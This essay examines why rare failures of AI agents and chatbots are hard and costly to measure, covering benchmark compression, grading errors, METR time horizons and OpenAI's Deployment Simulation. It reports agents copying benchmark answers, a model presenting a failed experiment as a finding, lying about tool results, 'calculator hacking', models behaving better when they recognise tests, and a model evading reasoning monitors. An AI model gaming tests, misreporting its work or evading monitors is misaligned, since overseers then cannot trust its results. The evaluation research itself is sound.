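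This works because most of the questions are redundant. Dropping a question loses little information if nearly every model answers it correctly, or if 50 other questions separate strong models from weak ones in the same way.

The best method Hugging Face found for reducing the cost of evaluating agents cuts it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that agents completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones.

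The saving is smaller for agents partly because their results are noisier. Measuring a 50% success rate on a single task with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 25 rollouts, so a handful of tasks can't give a stable ranking. A task that separates two models well under one scaffold may not do so under another. Each remaining task also still needs a complete rollout, which can take hundreds of steps. Hugging Face found no general way to compress benchmarks that require the agent to train new models.

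These methods are all designed to preserve rankings, which is easier than measuring rare failures. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has few tasks with a success rate below 70%, so most of its failures may happen on tasks the filter removes. Compression is useful for comparing mediocre agents with less testing, but it helps much less with very reliable ones.

Importance sampling could help a company that runs customer service agents, because the company can tell from its records how often customers make each kind of request. Benchmark designers usually have no such records.

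### Grading errors set a floor

A test also has to mark each rollout correctly. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is e, the grader passes a share a of the failures, and it fails a share b of the successes. The measured failure rate is then

e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

If a is 10% and b is 1%, a poor agent's score is roughly right, but a very good agent's score mostly reflects the grader's mistakes:

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
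|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% |

If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the measured rate is 1.09%, an update that reduces the true rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the measured rate by only 7%. More rollouts would make the 1.09% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't bring it closer to 0.1%.

People can lower this floor by checking the rollouts that the grader marked as failures. In 10,000 rollouts at a true failure rate of 0.1%, the grader would mark about 109 as failures, of which nine would be real. A reviewer could find those nine by checking 109 rollouts instead of 10,000. Finding the tenth real failure would take far more work, because it would be among the 9,891 rollouts that the grader passed.

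The airline part of τ-bench shows how large grading errors can be. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. The benchmark could also pass agents that had failed. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks.

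Repeating a flawed task doesn't average out its error, because the grader checks against the same wrong answer every time. Removing the flawed tasks raised all the agents' accuracy. It also made them look much better calibrated, because an agent that had confidently given a correct answer no longer counted as overconfident.

The cleaned set has only 26 tasks, too few to support claims of high reliability, because an undetected error in just one task could make a perfect agent fail 3.8% of the time. SWE-bench Verified and other coding benchmarks carry the same risk, since a test may require a specific error message and reject a fix that produces a different but equally sensible one.

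Agents can also be marked correct without solving the task. Princeton researchers found that agents taking GAIA could open a file containing the answers, and that some had gone straight to websites with copies of them. They removed the answers from the file and blocked the known sites. An agent that cheats this way can pass every time, so repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge safety violations, and they acknowledge that this method has its own reliability problems. If the judge wrongly reports a violation in one in 200 rollouts, researchers can't confirm a violation rate of one in 10,000 without checking its reports.

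### METR's time horizons

τ-bench requests are short compared with much professional work. METR measures how agents do on longer tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

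METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. The fitted curve could be extended to give an estimate, but this would be a large extrapolation. For example, if an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours, the extended curve gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about one minute.

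The curve fits badly for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A small improvement could therefore move a 99% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% ones, which is reasonable but untested.

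By early 2026, the test collection also had few tasks that were difficult for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

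*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports results from a new collection of tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months of progress, so the old tasks could no longer separate models released a year apart.

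The models also usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but they did worse when success required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks like these too, but grading these tasks takes experts' time, and experts may disagree.

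Testing agents on long tasks is expensive partly because people have to do the tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. Fifty tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours of human work and, at the same rates, cost more than $10 million.

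Running the agents is quick by comparison. METR says that about 1,000 rollouts should in theory take a day, but repairing tasks and checking for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. More computing power would do little to speed up this human work.

Estimates of how long people take to do the tasks also add uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of the rate of progress than of the length of task an agent can complete.

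The horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

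Naam's title overstates the result. His comparison estimates METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But only a very large error in the index could explain a 33-fold gap. The comparison is good evidence that success on tidy tasks doesn't carry over directly to ordinary work. METR had also found this when it graded agents' work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

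### Epoch AI's hand-graded work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff graded the results to the same standard as a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

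A 65% score counts as a failed task, because an editor would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

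Meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them, for the same reason that pass^k falls as k grows. If a task had 20 independent requirements and an agent met each one 98% of the time, it would meet all 20 on only 67% of attempts.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

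In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Using the same models to grade this kind of work would therefore be cheap but unreliable, because they would probably miss the mistakes that Epoch's staff caught.

Epoch drops tasks that the models have mastered. It had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This leaves the tasks that models fail, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. Producing an acceptable chart most of the time is enough only because someone at Epoch can look at each chart before using it.

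Hand grading would be impractical for measuring very rare failures. Showing 99.9% reliability requires 3,000 attempts without a failure, and at an hour each, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to grade them. For now, the models fall short on these tasks so often that Epoch needs only a small number of attempts to detect it.

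## Predicting rare misbehaviour in chatbots before release

Developers usually test a chatbot for a particular kind of misbehaviour with hundreds to thousands of prompts, but the released model may answer billions of queries a day. If it answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A rate that high would produce 3 million failures in a billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million replies without a failure, and a model failing at that rate would still produce 1,000 failures in a billion queries.

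For some behaviours, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon, even a few failures may be too many, so researchers have looked for ways to predict failure rates without waiting for failures to happen.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is 100,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour than a prompt with a probability of one in a billion. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, uses such differences to forecast failures, even when none of the tested prompts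 has caused one yet.

The developer takes a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and measures the elicitation probability p of each. It then converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, predicts a simple pattern for the highest scores in many large samples. If ψ is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above it falls along a straight line as ψ rises:

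ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. They then extend it to the score that only one prompt in 100,000, or one in a million, should exceed. They convert that score back into a probability, which is their forecast for the riskiest prompt in a deployment with that many prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a probability of 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have an exponent of 1.78, or about 1 in 60.

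The developer can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when n prompts each get one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that a chatbot gives at least one harmful reply after release can be close to 100% even if no single prompt is very risky. For example, a million prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply will produce about ten on average.

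### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues needed far more prompts to check the forecasts than to make them. For each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies.

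About 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large could make little practical difference.

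The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time and was off by a factor of 250 on average.

A more realistic test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word from the instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But the test needed at least a million replies, 100 or more to each of 10,000 prompts, so it saved less testing than calculating from word probabilities.

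Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody had asked for. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about situations such as being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do with real tools.

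Only ten prompts determine the fitted line, so the forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. In the earlier example, the line implies that about one prompt in 2.4 billion has a better than even chance of producing the behaviour. If the tenth-riskiest prompt's elicitation probability were 1 in 215,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast would fall to about one prompt in a trillion. It would fall even though that prompt is riskier, because the risk would then seem to grow more slowly as the number of prompts increases.

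Averaging over many random samples halved the error in forecasts of how common risky prompts were, but a developer with one small sample can't do that. The tests also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues point out that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but they had no data to show that the line stays straight that far.

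### Deployment Simulation

Those forecasts used prompts written by a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method, Deployment Simulation, that uses real user messages instead. OpenAI picks a random user message from a recent conversation with the old model, deletes everything after it, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

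Like Tesla's shadow mode, the simulation tests the new model on real situations that arose while it wasn't in control, and nobody acts on its output. The simulation covers only one reply, so it can miss problems that develop as the user responds. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, lying about a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and anything with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

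For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a final set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team inspected the real rates until the next day.

### What the GPT-5.4 forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the models. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give the same median.

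The rates often changed little between models, so one could also have got a median error of about 1.5 by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. On the statistical test that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall than this assumption. An earlier analysis had favoured the simulation, partly because someone had copied one of the old rates incorrectly.

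The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, as some of the rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
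| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast that assumed the old rate would continue. This comparison favours the simulation because choosing behaviours that changed a lot guarantees that the old rate will be a poor forecast. A developer also doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

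A fairer comparison is between the simulation and OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the rate at which models produced forbidden content had 13 large changes. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the difficult prompts predicted seven, about as many as guessing would.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's announcement says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times the usual size, but this one was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Chance can't explain the gap, because at the real rate a simulation of 200,000 conversations would have contained about 70 cases, while the forecast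 corresponds to three or four.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and that without its contribution the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used for the simulation and for the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

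Nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

The same graders produced both the forecast and the real rate, so comparing the two can't reveal mistakes the graders make in both. If a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, both rates will include about 10 false cases per 100,000 and will look more alike than they should. The median error measures how well OpenAI predicted its graders' verdicts, so it is useful only insofar as those verdicts are right.

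### Behaviours too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The behaviour would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations.

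Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one, because an automated audit first has to detect it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. If the assumption holds, this is good evidence against new misbehaviour above that rate.

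Calculator hacking is the main evidence that such audits work. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their audit found it. This is encouraging because the old model's conversations contained no examples to copy. But this is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

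### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when the conversation looks like a test. Suppose it misbehaves on 1% of the requests it takes to be real and never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.01%, which is 100 times too low.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by showing transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. Those evaluations often had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

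They also looked for signs of awareness of testing in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test about 27% of the time in tests designed to provoke scheming, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 cases in both real and simulated conversations. These figures may be too low, because a model could recognise a test without writing about it. But the close match between real and simulated conversations on each measure suggests that awareness of testing adds little error to Deployment Simulation, at least for ordinary chat.

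### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. When a coding agent calls a tool to run a program or open a web page, the simulation has to supply a result. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the tool's response. To make the responses realistic, it gives that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge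 did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows that the sessions looked real to one judge, which was based on the same model that made up the responses. A better check is to compare the rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own sessions, the simulated rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The method probably works less well when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because the original session then gives little guidance about what the tools would have returned.

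OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If the monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI found that Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to, so missed misbehaviour may explain little of the drop, but it's impossible to tell from the flags alone.

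Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. It said that because the model recognised tests more often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the news site Transformer.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion probabilities

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could reach rarer failures by sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling. This is importance sampling, the same technique that made dangerous traffic more frequent in the driving simulators. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on language models small enough to check its estimates.

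In the study, a failure meant that the model ranked a particular token, a word or part of a word, as the most likely next one. The inputs were random strings of, for example, English words or hexadecimal digits. Each target token ranked first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain random sampling would usually have found no failures.

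To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. Even then, a one-in-a-billion token would have appeared only about four times, so these estimates have an error of about 50% for the rarest tokens.

One of their importance sampling methods sampled individual tokens more often if they tended to push the model towards the target. Another changed the input one token at a time and favoured changes that brought the model closer to the target, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination. This second method did better on the larger models, where such combinations probably matter more.

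Both methods have to find some inputs that trigger the failure, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the chance of getting any one of them is easy to calculate.

The researchers therefore also tried methods that don't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. The best of these splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true. In these tests, it beat random sampling but did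 worse than importance sampling.

Applying importance sampling to a real chatbot would be much harder. The weights depend on how likely each input is in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton knew this exactly because they had defined the random strings themselves, but nobody knows how likely a user is to type a particular message. A harmful reply also usually runs to many tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

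### How to score the estimates

It isn't obvious which of these methods is best, because the answer depends on how the scoring treats different errors. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The larger penalty for low estimates makes sense if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often produces zeros when it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

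In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that developers couldn't make this adjustment, because those who need an estimate don't have the true probabilities. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

The ranking of the methods changed with how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's new method did best on two of the three models, and roughly tied on the third, when the two errors were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the older method of recombining internal states beat it, because the older method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu have an interest in a scoring rule that favours their method, but their objection to the adjustment is sound, and they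 report the unfavourable results. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the danger.

### RareTrap's sequential sampling

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that reaches rare failures in stages. It needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues applied it to extremely long or endlessly repetitive replies, which waste a lot of computing power.

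RareTrap begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies. It makes small changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the reply below the length of the shortest one it kept, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It then keeps the best 100 of these and repeats the process. Each round reaches replies about ten times rarer than the last. If the target length is reached in the m-th group, the estimated probability is

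0.1^(m−1) × share of the m-th group that reaches the target

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target length was 20,000 tokens. The longest tenth of replies in the first group had at least 878 tokens, and this cutoff rose to 1,719 in the second group and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. That many random prompts would have produced only about one reply that long, too few for a useful estimate.

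In four cases where the failure was common enough to count directly, RareTrap's average estimate agreed with the direct count to within statistical uncertainty. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures.

The method also needs a measure of how close each reply came to failing. Length works well because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to a 20,000-token failure than a shorter reply is. Whether a chatbot reveals a password is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't show how close a reply came to failing unless the tester can also measure something like each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws out the password.

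### The prompts behind each estimate

RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, so its prompts look nothing like ordinary messages. When the prompts used the vocabulary of Nemotron Nano 9B, the model under test, 54.5% of the replies were longer than 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.93% when they used another model's vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100.

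Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as failure rates in real use. They estimate that GPT-5.4 exceeds 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of their prompts, but this doesn't mean it would do so 13 million times in a billion ordinary queries. The estimates are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts, if the models also run at comparable settings.

Deployment Simulation uses the prompts closest to those a released model will receive, but they still come from the previous few months. To test how much the age of the prompts matters, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI found that accuracy fell most where current use differs most from the old conversations, especially in technical work and tasks for agents. Outside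 researchers can still use public conversations to make a rough forecast without access to private data.

An average like this can hide a large change in one kind of failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one in 1,000 prompts that use a certain trick, and to no other prompts. If one message in 10,000 uses the trick, the failure rate is one in 10 million, far too low for Deployment Simulation to measure. If the trick then spreads online and one message in 100 uses it, the failure rate rises to one in 100,000. The model hasn't changed, but a billion messages now produce 10,000 failures instead of 100. Jones and colleagues' forecasts would miss this increase too, because they assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test.

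## Whether software agents will face the same limit as cars

In 2024, Musk complained that Tesla could train driving software faster than it could test it. Software agents still fail so often on long tasks that a tester can collect 100 failures in a few hundred attempts. Whether they will reach the limit Musk described depends on how reliable they need to be, how quickly testers can run and grade trials, and how much harm a mistake does.

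### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. With each additional nine, the system fails one-tenth as often.

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) argued that self-driving cars seemed stuck while language and image models improved quickly because benchmarks measure average performance, whereas a car has to match people at avoiding rare disasters. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%). Redwood Research, an AI safety group working on worst-case behaviour, had got a text model to 99.997%, between four and five nines.

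Vance called these rough estimates, and they depend on what counts as a trial. Counting miles instead of decisions removes two nines. One reader replied that a driver can correct most bad decisions with the next one, so few of the 100 decisions per mile are matters of life and death. Others noted that people have spent a century designing roads and vehicles around human mistakes. These objections are fair, but even eight nines per mile is a very high standard.

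Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called progress a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. He said that production software, unlike casual programming, resembles driving because a mistake can create a security hole and expose millions of people's personal data.

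Patel compared this with a human driver who makes a mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, which is about how long a full-time driver would take to cover that distance. Seven years of full-time work is 14,000 hours, which 1,000 copies of a coding agent would complete in 14 hours. If an agent made a serious mistake only once in seven years of work, a company running 1,000 copies would still see one or two a day. But a tester running 1,000 copies could also collect seven years of experience overnight.

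Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the Princeton reliability study in *New Paper* in early 2026. They wrote that agents working alone in high-stakes jobs need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubted that agents based on language models were on track to get there. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. But they didn't expect that trend to hold, because they expected each nine to be as hard to gain as the one before.

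Vance, Karpathy and the Princeton researchers all rely on that rule, but none of them measured it. It is a reasonable guess from experience.

### What agents have achieved since

Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could when Vance or Karpathy made these arguments. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's longest 50% time horizon is now 27 hours.

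Software agents have gained far fewer nines than self-driving cars. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. All of these success rates are below 90%, the first nine. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes.

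These figures may understate progress, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve. Agents probably have several nines of reliability on some short, routine tasks, but nobody bothers to report it. For long tasks, creating and grading them is still a bigger problem than waiting for failures. Agents will face the limit Musk described later, if they become reliable enough.

### A model of evaluation time

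A simple formula gives the time a test takes:

evaluation time = failures needed × time per trial ÷ (failure rate × trials run in parallel)

The number of trials is the number of failures needed divided by the failure rate, and the rest of the formula converts trials into time. The number of failures needed is the same as for cars: 100 for a 10% error, and about 950 across two versions to detect a 20% improvement. The zero-failure bound also uses the same value as for cars, which is 3, although that test passes only if no failures happen.

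The table assumes 100 failures and trials that run day and night. The cars average 25 miles per hour, so each mile takes 2.4 minutes. Each coding task takes the agent 24 hours, which makes it a much longer task than one that takes a person a day.

| Trial | Trials in parallel | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mile of driving | 100 | 4 hours | 17 days | 4.6 years |
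| Two-minute support task | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 139 days |
| Day-long coding task | 1,000 | 10 days | 2.7 years | 274 years |

A mile of driving and a support task take about the same time, so the support agent's advantage comes almost entirely from running more copies. For the coding agent, 1,000 copies don't make up for trials that last 600 times as long as the car's. Detecting a 20% improvement in a coding agent that fails once in 100 tasks would take 95 days. If METR's trend continued, the best agents would be able to handle tasks nearly twice as long by then.

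Combining the formula with Karpathy's rule gives a stronger argument for an eventual bottleneck than the one he made. If each nine takes the same amount of engineering but ten times as much testing, testing must eventually take longer than engineering, unless the number of parallel trials also grows tenfold with each nine. A car company would need ten times as many cars each time. Patel expected the world's supply of AI computing to grow tenfold in a year or two, at least as fast as Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained nines, so for short tasks, using more computing power to run more trials might be enough to keep up for some years.

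Running more copies of an agent at once saves time but not money. Rollouts in HAL cost $1.84 on average, and at that price 100 million support tasks would cost $184 million, whether they took a week or a year. Short tasks probably cost less, but even at a tenth of the price, 100 million of them would cost about $18 million.

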